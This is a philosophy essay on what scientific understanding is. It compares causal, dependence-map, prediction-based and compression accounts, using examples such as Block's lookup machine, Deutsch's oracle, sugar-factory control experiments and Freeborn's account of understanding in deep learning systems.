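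We can't prefer "red" just because it covers more of the circumstances in which the pigeon would peck. If the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it or tickles its chin, then "the pigeon saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle" covers even more circumstances, and a complete list of triggers covers them all. Scientists don't explain events with such lists. If rabbits are scarce because foxes have multiplied, an ecologist blames the foxes, not "more foxes or a flood or an outbreak of rabbit influenza". According to Franklin-Hall, requiring explanations to hold under many background conditions would not rule out these lists, because we could simply write all the necessary conditions into them.

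In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) argues that, on Woodward's theory, we explain an event to identify interventions that would have changed it. Suppose a pigeon pecks at a scarlet target. Explaining the peck by saying that the target was "red" gives us all the information in "scarlet rather than cyan", and more. It also lets us infer that changing only the target's colour would have prevented the peck. From a list of everything that could trigger a peck, we learn only that removing every trigger would have prevented it. The list is compatible with the pigeon having pecked because someone tickled it, in which case the colour made no difference.

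This seems a good answer to the charge that Woodward's theory commits him to preferring the list. It also shows why predicting a wide range of cases isn't enough. The complete list would be best for predicting whether the pigeon would peck on any occasion. But to work out what to change on this occasion, someone would also have to know that nobody had fed or tickled the pigeon, and they cannot learn that from a general rule, however many cases it covers.

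### Laws without known causes

These examples assume that we can find out what causes what. Jansson (2014), in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement*, thinks this assumption makes some disputes in the history of science hard to understand. Leibniz complained that Newton's theory of gravity explained nothing, because it seemed to require bodies to act on one another across empty space. Newton denied that his theory was only a tool for calculation, but admitted that he had not discovered the cause of gravity. On Jansson's reading, he believed his laws explained the movements of the planets and the tides, and he left their causes open. If all explanation is causal, Newton's position would be confused, because someone who is unsure of the causes should be equally unsure whether they have an explanation.

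In a 2003 book, Woodward argued that we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen to the tides if the moon's orbit were twice as large, even if no real process could move the moon without affecting the tides in some other way. (The moon's tidal pull weakens with the cube of its distance, so it would be an eighth as strong.) Jansson objects that the equations answer this question only if we have already decided what causes what. Astronomers can use the same laws to calculate the sun's mass from a planet's motion, but the planet's motion does not explain the sun's mass. As with the flagpole, either quantity can be calculated from the other. Newton's equations also allow that mass merely accompanies the real cause of the attraction, as a low barometer reading accompanies low pressure.

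Jansson is right that the equations do not determine the direction of explanation. It is less clear that Newton's position refutes the causal theory. Newton may have known a cause of the tides without knowing the mechanism, just as a cook can know that onions make her eyes water without knowing how. Jansson would reply that Newton's doubts went beyond the mechanism, but whether they did is a question for historians.

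One could instead allow laws to explain events without appeal to causes. Jansson points out that this would bring back the flagpole problem. On causal theories, the shadow does not explain the pole's height because it does not cause that height. But if some explanations are not causal, this reason is not enough, because deducing the height from the shadow might be a non-causal explanation.

Some explanations seem to be non-causal. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, but his death did not cause her widowhood in the way that the poison caused his death. We can easily answer the what-if question: if he had lived, she would not have become a widow that day. But Woodward's theory does not cover this case, because the connection comes from the meaning of "widow". Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, suggests that we either use "cause" in a very broad sense or speak of dependence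 instead. Dependence has a direction, since Xanthippe's widowhood depends on Socrates's death and not the other way round. But Grimm takes that direction for granted, so Jansson could still ask where it comes from.

### Understanding as a map of dependences

Woodward's theory concerns what an explanation must contain. A person can have a good explanation and not understand it, so we also need an account of what the person must do with it. Grimm starts with what the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls a causal map. In the coffee-shop case, the map has a point for each factor, including the woman's knee, the music, the time of day and the colour of the cup. Only the knee has an arrow to the spill.

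He calls these maps "mobile" because each point stands for something that could have been different. To grasp such a map properly, a person must be able to anticipate how changing one point would or would not change the others. Accepting an expert's assurance that the map is accurate isn't enough.

Grimm applies this to a case from Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down, and the fire chief tells the owner's young son that faulty wiring caused it. Pritchard says that the boy now knows the cause but does not understand why the house burned down, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Grimm thinks it depends on what the boy does with the information. He might simply accept it, as we accept a calculator's result that 207 + 86 = 293 without seeing why it must be true. But if he sees that the house would not have burned down with sound wiring, he understands a little. The fire chief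 understands much more, because he can also say what fault in the wiring started the fire. Similarly, a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds make the cook's eyes water can predict that another vegetable containing them would do the same. Grimm's view accounts well for the fact that understanding comes in degrees, and it implies that a few well-chosen what-if questions would show how much the boy had understood.

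Answers to what-if questions might not show whether someone came to understand by luck. Suppose that, to deceive you, someone invents a story about how a disease spreads through the body, and the story happens to be true. Jonathan Kvanvig once held that you would then understand how the disease spreads, but Pritchard denies it. Grimm agrees with Pritchard in one paper, and in another he is more willing to allow that understanding can be lucky. You would give the same answers to what-if questions however you had learned the story, so anyone who agrees with Pritchard must also ask about your sources.

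In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén extends the idea of a map to understanding a whole phenomenon. On this account, someone understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. They understand it in proportion to the model's accuracy and comprehensiveness. A model is inaccurate if it misrepresents some of the dependences, and less than comprehensive if it leaves some out. The context affects how good the model must be before we say that someone "understands", and which dependences matter. For example, a physician and an ecologist would expect someone who understands human mating to know quite different things.

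Dellsén's account of understanding includes non-causal dependence and the absence of dependence. Before Galileo, many people believed that heavier objects fall faster. When he showed that an object's acceleration in free fall does not depend on its mass, people understood falling better, although they still could not explain why things fall. Dellsén therefore holds that understanding a phenomenon does not always require an explanation of it, whereas Grimm's view links the two. Learning that mass makes no difference also improves people's predictions, because they can stop adjusting for it.

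### What a map of arrows leaves out

Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, accept Dellsén's central idea, but they argue that his account does not distinguish a scientist's understanding from a layperson's. Their main example is a pair of equations that ecologists use for a predator and its prey, the Lotka–Volterra equations. If *x* is the number of hares in an area and *y* the number of lynx, then

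d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy*
d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. The hares would multiply at rate α if no lynx ate them, and β measures how quickly the lynx kill them. The parameter δ measures how much the lynx population gains from the hares it eats, and lynx die at rate γ.

Suppose someone draws a map of hare and lynx populations, with an arrow to each population from everything that affects it, and gets every arrow right. By Dellsén's standards the map is accurate and comprehensive, but it does not show that the populations rise and fall in cycles. When hares are plentiful the lynx multiply, then the hares decline, the lynx starve and the hares recover. Linnemann and Michels conclude that someone could grasp the map and still fall short of scientific understanding.

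A what-if question makes the gap easier to see. Suppose hunters start killing both species at the same rate. From the arrows, we can tell that this will affect both populations, and we might guess that both will shrink. In the equations, the average populations over a full cycle are γ/δ for hares and α/β for lynx. If, for illustration, α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, there are 25 hares and 10 lynx on average. Hunting at a rate of 0.2 lowers α to 0.8 and raises γ to 0.7, so the averages become 35 hares and 8 lynx. Nobody could have worked out from the arrows alone that hunting would make hares more common.

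Linnemann and Michels propose letting a map include amounts and rates, as Woodward's variables do, and not just arrows. They also propose judging a map by its "scientific model embeddedness", or how closely it matches the established scientific models of the subject. They offer no formula for this, but they require that a bare map of arrows always give less understanding than a map that keeps all the real information in the scientific model. Someone who has the full model may still gain from also having the bare map, because it can help them recognise the same structure in other subjects.

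This repair gives the right result for the hares and lynx, but comparing a map with established models seems a roundabout way to identify the fault. The map of arrows is inadequate because it leaves too many what-if questions unanswered, which would be true even if no ecologist had written the equations. A map might also closely match an established model that is itself wrong, so we would still have to check the map against the world.

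Linnemann and Michels also object that Dellsén's account ignores scientists' understanding of the limits of their models. Treating a basketball as a single point that does not spin works well for estimating the angle of a shot, but not for questions about spin or air resistance. Engineers can use a small model in a tank to study the waves a submarine makes at the surface, but only if they scale the speed by the square root of the ratio of the lengths. A four-metre model of a hundred-metre submarine must travel at a fifth of the real vessel's speed. And a biologist who counts the fish in a lake with a net must remember that the smallest fish escape through the mesh. Linnemann and Michels argue that the account leaves out such knowledge because it concerns how a model relates to the world, rather than dependences within the thing the model represents.

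They would therefore add the limits of each scientific model to the part of the map that relies on it. Knowing more of these limits would count as understanding more. Where a scientific model does not apply, no map based on it could be good enough for scientific understanding.

This requirement is stricter than Woodward's, since he allows a relationship to explain things within its range even if nobody knows where that range ends. The two requirements are compatible if Woodward's concerns the explanation and the stricter one concerns the person using it. A basketball coach who knows the simple model but not its limits can correctly explain why a flat throw fell short, but may then use the model to advise a player about backspin without realizing that this advice is less reliable.

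## Could someone give every right answer and not understand?

Woodward's theory specifies the information an explanation must contain, and someone could in principle write all of it down as a long list of what-if questions and answers. A person with the list could answer any of the questions by finding the right line. Two well-known thought experiments describe similar cases, a machine with a stored reply to every remark and an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment.

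### A machine with its answers on tape

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues against the idea that intelligence is just the ability to behave in certain ways. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever. He criticizes a version of Alan Turing's test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for, say, an hour, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

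Block first removes the judge from the test, because judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block's improved version defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

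He then describes a machine that has this capacity. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A large team goes through them all and records on tape every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up.

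The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He accepts that Martians with mental processes quite different from ours could be intelligent, and claims only that looking up stored replies is not a way of being intelligent.

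The obvious objection is that the tape would be too big to exist. Block starts from an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour-long conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because his opponents were saying what intelligence *is*.

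That is a fair objection to defining understanding as giving right answers. It is much weaker against treating right answers as evidence of understanding, since nobody will ever meet a machine with the complete tape. But when there are few possible questions, a full table is easy to make. A child can memorize the multiplication table up to twelve times twelve and answer every question in it without knowing what multiplication is.

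Some of Block's opponents might add that an intelligent system must avoid a search that grows explosively with the length of the conversation. Block notes that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on the system's inner workings. He also imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. This computer needs no tape, and he thinks it isn't intelligent either, though he says so more tentatively. His caution is sensible because, unlike the lookup, the calculation contains something that corresponds to each step of your reasoning.

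His human examples are more useful for thinking about understanding. Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Someone who knows only English memorises replies in Chinese. Both performances are good evidence that somebody understands chess or Chinese, but they misleadingly suggest that it is the performer.

### An oracle for experiments

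In *The Theory of Everything* (1996), the physicist David Deutsch argues against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only an instrument for making predictions. He asks us to imagine that an extraterrestrial gives us an oracle that can predict the outcome of any possible experiment but offers no explanations. If instrumentalists were right, we would have no further use for theories except as entertainment.

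Deutsch thinks we would need theories as much as ever. Engineers could describe a spaceship and a test flight to the oracle and learn how the ship would perform, but they would have to design the ship first. If the oracle predicted an explosion at take-off, they would still have to work out how to prevent it, and for that they would need to understand how the ship was supposed to work. The oracle would therefore replace experiments rather than theories. Deutsch adds that we already have such an oracle, the physical world, which gives us the result of any experiment we can carry out.

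But the engineers could learn more from the oracle than this suggests. Suppose the ship has 100 parts and each comes in two versions. The engineers couldn't ask about all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible designs, but they could start from the design that explodes and ask about changing one part at a time. If a single change would prevent the explosion, they will find it within 100 questions and then know a cause of the explosion in Woodward's sense. So repeated predictions can give people what they need to build an explanation.

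Deutsch's point still holds in a weaker form. If the engineers have to change two of the 100 parts together, there are 4,950 pairs to try, and if they have to change three, there are 161,700 combinations. Someone who understands rockets would know which to try first. Listing the combinations also requires someone to decide what counts as a part.

Deutsch concedes that for weather forecasting, a perfect oracle would satisfy us almost as well as a theory. But real forecasts are imperfect, and it helps to know the reasons for them. He would take more precautions, for example, if tomorrow's wind were going to come from a distant hurricane rather than a nearby area of high pressure.

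Deutsch (2016) goes further and argues that strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist, because testing any theory requires an account of which factors would spoil the experiment. This is plausible for theories that people devise and test, but harder to apply to the oracle. Its owners could have excellent grounds for trusting it, such as a long record of success, without having any idea how it works.

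### What the owner of a complete table would lack

Deutsch's engineers lack understanding partly because they don't know what to ask. We can remove that difficulty by returning to the two petrol stations, each of which charges its own costs plus half its rival's price. Suppose a clerk has a table of both prices for every combination of costs, including cases in which a regulator fixes one price or a station stops watching its rival. If we ask him what the second station will charge when its costs are 3 and its rival's price is fixed at 8, he finds the line and answers 7. If we ask why, he can find another line and reply that the station would have charged 6 if its rival had charged 6.

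The clerk has all the information he needs by Woodward's standard. Most epistemologists would say he still doesn't grasp it, but they explain grasping in different ways.

Kvanvig describes understanding as seeing the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. The clerk has the pieces, one line at a time, but never needs to connect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kvanvig's connections hold between the contents of a person's beliefs, while Grimm and others think we grasp a relation out in the world. The difference matters when someone's beliefs fit together well but are false, though the clerk lacks understanding on either view.

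Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that a person who grasps a reason has "cognitive control" over it. She spells this out as a set of abilities. If *q* is the reason why *p*, someone who understands why *p* can, in suitable circumstances:

- follow another person's explanation of why *p*
- explain why *p* in their own words
- draw the conclusion that *p* from the information that *q*
- draw a similar conclusion, *p*′, from similar information, *q*′
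- give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*
- give *q*′ as the explanation when told that *p*′

Block's machine is a problem for this list. Its tape could include a good explanation, in Aunt Bertha's words, of anything she could explain in an hour. If Hills's abilities were only abilities to produce the right sentences, the machine would have them all. The list excludes the machine and the clerk only if "draw the conclusion" means to infer it. The clerk doesn't infer the price of 7 from the regulator's decision, but reads what is printed beside it. So Hills too has to consider where the answers come from.

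We can often test for understanding by removing a line from the table. The clerk can't answer the question that line covered, but a person who knows how the stations set their prices can work out the missing number.

Zagzebski also requires that people who understand be able to state their reasons. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates makes a similar demand when he says that cookery is not an art, because the cook, unlike the doctor, cannot give a reason for what he does. This seems too strict as a general requirement. A mechanic who can show an apprentice exactly what would happen if the belt slipped, but can't put it into words, surely understands something about the engine.

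### Is grasping anything more than knowledge?

Other philosophers think that talk of grasping makes understanding seem more mysterious than it is. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding why something happened requires no abilities beyond the reliable ones involved in knowing a correct explanation of it. Paulina Sliwa says the parent in the house fire example understands better than the child because the parent knows more. Amber Riaz describes full understanding as a kind of "hyper-knowledge", which includes knowing why slightly different situations call for different judgements.

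Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding: not know-how*, argues that their opponents confuse two kinds of ability. Making a vase on a potter's wheel takes a practical, bodily ability. A beginner may produce a vase by fiddling with the clay, but only a potter can do it reliably when the clay is full of air bubbles. Knowledge also takes a reliable ability. Someone who sees that a traffic light is red knows its colour because they would also have noticed if it had been green. Someone who guesses correctly doesn't know. Yet nobody concludes that knowing the colour of a traffic light is a practical skill like pottery. Sullivan thinks the abilities involved in understanding, such as drawing conclusions and answering questions, are of the same cognitive kind. If so, understanding could require these abilities and still be nothing more than knowledge.

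A defender of Hills can reply that a homeowner who comes to understand the fire gains an ability, since he can now protect his next house, whereas using our eyesight to learn that the light is red gives us only another fact. But the homeowner may just be applying ordinary reasoning to his new knowledge, as Khalifa would expect.

If the clerk lacks only knowledge, we should be able to supply it by adding lines to his table, such as "raising the first station's price by 2 raises the second's by 1". But he could memorise those lines too and still not use them to work anything out. Lewis Carroll made the same point in an 1895 story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles keeps adding the further premise that the conclusion follows from the premises so far, and the tortoise accepts each addition without drawing the conclusion.

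So understanding can't consist only of stored statements, however many there are. This counts against the simplest version of the view that understanding is knowledge. It doesn't refute Khalifa, who never denied that people must reason and claims that the reasoning is ordinary. In *EMU and inference*, Newman (2013) objects that Khalifa's model ignores the role of inference in scientific understanding. Ordinary arithmetic is enough for the petrol stations, but the inferences in a subject like hydrodynamics may well require years of special training.

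### Being told, and being lucky

Hills denies that people can generally pass on understanding by telling each other, as they can with the time of a train. If she is right, understanding is more than knowledge of an explanation. Someone might learn from a book that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat, and still be unable to make the connection for themselves. Zagzebski agrees that understanding can't be passed on by telling. She says a good teacher can only recreate the conditions in which it arises and hope that the pupil acquires it.

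Grimm and another philosopher, Kenneth Boyd, think that understanding can sometimes be passed on. Boyd argues that some things are so easy to understand that being told is enough. Sullivan's version of the house fire contains a good example, although she uses it for another purpose. The fire marshal tells the owner that a box of old 9-volt batteries sparked and that tape over the terminals would have prevented it. The owner remembers putting his tongue on such a battery as a child and feeling a jolt, and sees at once how the fire started. He tells his young daughter only that "old batteries caught fire", so, like the boy in Pritchard's version, she learns the cause but has no idea how it worked.

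The father seems to have acquired understanding from what the marshal told him, so Hills and Zagzebski can't be right that this never happens. They are right that the words alone weren't enough, because the daughter heard something similar and did not understand. How much understanding a person gets from an expert, or a commander from a staff officer, depends heavily on what the listener already knows.

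The role of luck is harder to settle. In a 2003 book, Kvanvig describes someone who can correctly answer any question about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. She answers from stored information that she sincerely believes, and she grasps how it fits together. Kvanvig thinks she understands the subject even if her information is true only by luck and she therefore doesn't *know* it.

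Pritchard thinks that luck rules out understanding in some cases but not in others. In his example, a man whose house has burned down asks someone dressed as a fire officer what caused the fire. If that person is a partygoer in costume who makes up an answer that happens to be right, Pritchard denies that the owner understands the fire, as with the invented story about the disease. But if the person is a real officer, and everyone else nearby in uniform is going to the party and would have given a false answer, Pritchard thinks the owner does understand, although he was too lucky in his choice of informant to have knowledge.

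In *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, Michael Hannon counts lucky understanding among the questions that have set the field's agenda, and intuitions about these cases vary. Both owners would answer questions about this fire equally well, so the difference between them matters mainly when someone has to decide whom to trust about the next fire.

### Skill without explanation

The clerk can answer questions about a system he might be unable to run. Conversely, some people seem to handle a system well without being able to answer questions about it.

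The classic evidence comes from Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. In one of their tasks, people managed a simulated sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ on each turn, and tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. The computer followed the rule

*P*ₜ = 2*W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁

where *P*ₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, *W*ₜ the new workforce in hundreds, and *P*ₜ₋₁ the previous output. Both ran from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the program also moved the output one step up or down at random. The rule is awkward because the previous output counts against the new one. If output is 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers, it jumps to 12,000. If the manager then keeps the same 900 workers, it falls back to 6,000.

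Afterwards, the participants filled in a questionnaire that tested whether they could predict the factory's output. For example, they had to say what would happen if there were 600 workers producing 6,000 tons and the workforce rose to 900. Berry and Broadbent found that practice improved people's control of the factory but not their answers. Verbal instruction did the reverse. People who controlled the factory better tended to answer worse. Across ten experimental conditions, nine of the correlations between the two scores were negative, with an average of −0.31, though only one of the ten was statistically significant by itself.

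Many psychologists took this as evidence of two ways of learning that interfere with each other, one deliberate and easy to report, the other unconscious. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (1995), Buchner, Funke and Berry, the last of whom had worked on the original study, offered a simpler explanation. With 12 levels of output and 12 of workforce, the factory has 144 possible moves. A good manager soon reaches the target and stays near it, and so sees the same few moves repeatedly, while a bad manager keeps missing the target and sees many more. Since the questionnaire samples from all 144 moves, the bad manager has an advantage in answering it.

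They tested this on 38 students at the University of Bonn, who each had two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who saw more different moves spent less time on target (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between time on target and correct answers was −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. A statistical procedure then separated out 28 students who were neither very good nor very bad at both tasks, and among them the correlation was −0.73. The procedure used those same two scores to form the group, which is a reason for caution about that figure. But it did not use the number of different moves, which was still related to both scores within the group, as the explanation predicts.

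A second experiment, with 81 students, supported the explanation only in part. Some students had the same target throughout, and others had a new one in each of three blocks. The second group saw more different moves, 39.5 on average against 31.1. By that explanation they should have done better on the 24 questions, but they answered fewer correctly, 8.2 against 9.7. Buchner and colleagues suggest that these students had seen too many moves to remember. They had picked up one simple rule, that the largest workforce gives the largest output and the smallest the smallest, and used it to answer questions about moves they had never seen.

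Some apparent skill at the task may involve little learning. Five of the 38 students in the first experiment said that the way to get 9,000 tons was to stick to 900 workers. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 managers who always hired 900, and these managers were on target in an average of 10.3 of 30 turns. The students averaged 7.6 in their first block and about 9 in their second.

People's goals also affect how they learn. Geddes (1997), in *The Effects of Learning Goals on Implicit and Explicit Learning*, used another of Berry and Broadbent's tasks, in which people interact with a simulated person, and found that three different goals led to three different modes of learning. Someone who scores poorly on the questionnaire may therefore have learned only what they needed to hit a target, because that was their goal.

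These results make it less plausible than the original ones did that a skilled manager understands the factory but can't express that understanding. Berry and Broadbent themselves suggested that people might store what they learn in something like a look-up table. Buchner and colleagues think this could still be right, though they doubt that the learning is wholly unconscious. If people do use such a table, a good manager resembles Block's machine with far fewer stored responses.

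The philosopher Peter Lipton argued, however, that people can understand something without being able to explain it. Someone who watches a mechanical model of the planets may see why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, but be unable to describe it. They could still use the model to show what would happen if Mars were further out, which requires more than remembering particular positions. Changing the factory manager's target would be a similar test. In the last block of the second experiment, students whose target kept changing hit it in an average of 6.3 turns out of 20, compared with 7.8 for those who had practised on a single target, so at least part of what the single-target group had learned was probably specific to that target.

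## Is the right kind of prediction all there is to understanding?

The clerk with the table of petrol prices gives right answers by a method that nobody would call understanding. Perhaps understanding is something other than prediction. Or perhaps the clerk predicts in the wrong way, and understanding is all, or nearly all, a matter of predicting in the right way. De Regt (2015) states this second view most boldly, in *Scientific understanding*. He holds that understanding a phenomenon is being able to use a theory to predict its behaviour. The theory doesn't have to be true, but the people who use it must find it intelligible.

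### Foreseeing without calculating

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), de Regt and Dennis Dieks, a philosopher of physics, call a theory "intelligible" to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms without doing exact calculations.

Their example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a vast number of molecules flying about and bouncing off the walls of their container. Heating a gas in a rigid, sealed container makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Pushing in a piston while keeping the temperature the same leaves the molecules less far to travel between walls, so they hit the walls more often, and the pressure again rises. Anyone who can follow this reasoning can predict how pressure varies with temperature and volume without calculating anything.

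The exact calculation takes longer. A molecule of mass *m* bouncing at speed *v* between two walls a distance *L* apart delivers momentum 2*mv* each time it hits one of them, and it returns to that wall every 2*L*/*v* seconds. Its average push on the wall is therefore *mv*²/*L*. Adding up *N* molecules moving in all directions in a volume *V* gives the pressure:

*p* = *Nm*⟨*v*²⟩ / 3*V*

where ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. The rough reasoning already contains the reason for the square. Speed counts once because faster molecules hit harder, and again because they hit more often.

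De Regt and Dieks contrast such a theory with an oracle much like Deutsch's, which would not satisfy scientists because they also want to grasp how the predictions come about. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, adopted the criterion because people can apply it by looking at what scientists can do with an idea. They classed AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an oracle of this kind. If a computer found the best possible battery material, they would not say that chemists understood it until the chemists could use the underlying principles elsewhere without a computer.

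Whether a theory is intelligible depends on who is using it. Lord Kelvin thought the test of understanding something in physics was whether we can make a mechanical model of it, while Erwin Schrödinger wanted theories that people can visualise. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt thinks that scientists' skills determine which of these qualities in a theory help them understand it.

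The criterion is good at telling a physicist from someone who merely has the physicist's software, but less good at telling an explanation from a handy rule. Physicists knew that the pressure of a gas times its volume is proportional to its absolute temperature long before they agreed that gases consist of molecules. Anyone who knows just this rule can see at a glance that heating a sealed gas will raise its pressure, but it takes the kinetic theory to explain why. *Understanding Physics* (2021), which uses thermodynamics as a case study, treats understanding that comes from knowing what a thing consists of as particularly deep.

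De Regt and Dieks could reply that the kinetic theory also lets physicists predict where the rule will fail, such as in a highly compressed gas, where the molecules themselves take up much of the space. This seems right, but it means the theory is better because we learn more from it about what the pressure depends on, not just because it makes prediction easy.

### The Martians and the stockbroker

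The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we assume it has certain beliefs and desires and will act rationally on them. A driver takes this stance towards the route-finding program when predicting that it will "want" to avoid a jam it "knows" about. Dennett holds that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in a way that people can reliably predict from the intentional stance.

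In 1981 Dennett imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from the physical stance, particle by particle. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares by telephone, and correctly predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But the broker could have pressed the buttons with a different finger, chosen other words or asked a colleague to call, and the effect on the market would have been the same. If the Martians do not see this, Dennett says, they have missed a real pattern.

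He then has a Martian compete with a human. They overhear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after an immense calculation, and cannot see how the human did it without one.

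At first the case seems to count against the view that understanding is prediction, because the Martians predict perfectly and still miss something. A defender of the view could reply that the Martians can't predict whether the share price will rise, because their physics has no term for a share price. But if we gave them a list of all the arrangements of particles that count as a rise, they would predict that correctly too, and still not see why so many different finger movements have the same result.

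So the case refutes the claim that correct prediction, however achieved, is understanding. It leaves open Dennett's own view, on which it matters whether the predictor uses the pattern. But the Martians miss a fact about dependence. The market depends on the order and not on the fingers that placed it, just as the pigeon's peck depended on the target being red and not on its being scarlet.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, even if nobody has found that description. His example is a picture of ten rows of 90 dots, forming alternate black and white squares, in which a computer has flipped some of the dots at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, or 900 yes-or-no answers. If the computer has flipped only 1% of the dots, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits in the most efficient code,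 so describing the squares and then the exceptions is much shorter. With 25% flipped, the exceptions take about 730 bits. With 50% flipped, they take all 900, and there is no longer any pattern to describe. In the same way, "he wants to buy 500 shares" is a far shorter description of the stockbroker than a list of his particles, and it still predicts a good deal of what he will do.

### Understanding as compression

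The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that short descriptions are central to understanding. Just before an exam, his logic students may be able to recite more facts about logic than he can. One of his fellow graduate students memorised an entire proof to write it out quickly. If he had forgotten one trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost, whereas a logician would have rebuilt it from a few rules and a general idea of how the proof goes.

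According to Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. What counts as useful depends on the context. To measure shortness he borrows an idea from information theory called minimum description length. If *H* is a general hypothesis about some data *D*, the total length is

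*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*)

where *L*(*H*) is the length of the hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the length of whatever we still have to specify once we have it. A good hypothesis makes the total much shorter than the data.

This explains what is wrong with the clerk. If each petrol station's costs can be any whole number from 1 to 100, his table needs 10,000 lines for the ordinary cases alone. Someone who knows how the stations set their prices can replace all those lines with one sentence.

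But the rewritten rules, which give the same prices and misdescribe how the stations set them, also fit into one sentence, so they compress the table just as well. We could tell the two sentences apart only by asking what-if questions. Wilkenfeld can prefer the right sentence because he includes causal information among the kinds that may be useful in a given context. His account then depends heavily on what counts as "useful", and compression alone would not be enough.

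One of several objections he considers is that someone might shorten a proof by noticing that it contains a run of similar symbols, which would not help them understand it. He answers that people don't find that sort of compression useful, though computers might. This answer seems weak because it relies on a fact about human memory. Someone with an unusual memory might well find the compression useful and still not understand the proof.

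Another objection is that his six-year-old daughter understands that he was late because a meeting ran long, even though this is a single fact with nothing to unpack. He replies that his definition only compares one person's understanding with another's. His wife has sat through such meetings and can say much more about why they overrun, so she understands his lateness better than their daughter does.

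Unlike de Regt, Wilkenfeld requires the representation to be accurate, at least until he sees a good reason to drop the requirement. De Regt and the philosopher Victor Gijsbers have argued that chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, did understand combustion.

### From Brahe's tables to Newton's law

The most recent of these accounts is meant to cover machines as well as people. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, says that an agent understands a property of a system if it meets four conditions. First, the agent contains an adequate model of part of the system. Second, the model tracks the property without merely memorising examples. Third, stable links connect the model's terms to the things they stand for. Fourth, the agent can use the model to derive roughly correct predictions of the property.

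The condition about memorising rules out Block's machine with its stored replies. Freeborn tests for memorising by changing details that should make no difference and checking that the predictions stay the same. He agrees with Wilkenfeld that understanding requires compression, but thinks it requires more. For instance, a program may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. This rule is very short and works on most photographs, but it fails when the cow is on a beach.

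Freeborn illustrates degrees of understanding with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded where Mars had been and could predict where it would be by filling in the gaps between his observations. Freeborn credits him with some understanding, though very little. Johannes Kepler understood more because he could derive the positions from an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton showed that the ellipse follows from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss went further by treating gravity as a field that spreads out evenly from its source. The field spreads over a sphere whose surface grows with the square of its radius, so it must weaken at the same rate.

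Freeborn describes each step as fitting the previous regularity into a more general model. Each step also lets us answer more what-if questions. We can't work out from Kepler's ellipse what would happen to the earth if the sun were four times as heavy. In Newton's theory, a planet takes 2π√(*a*³/*GM*) to go round an orbit of average radius *a*, where *M* is the sun's mass, so the earth's year would be half as long if it kept the same orbit.

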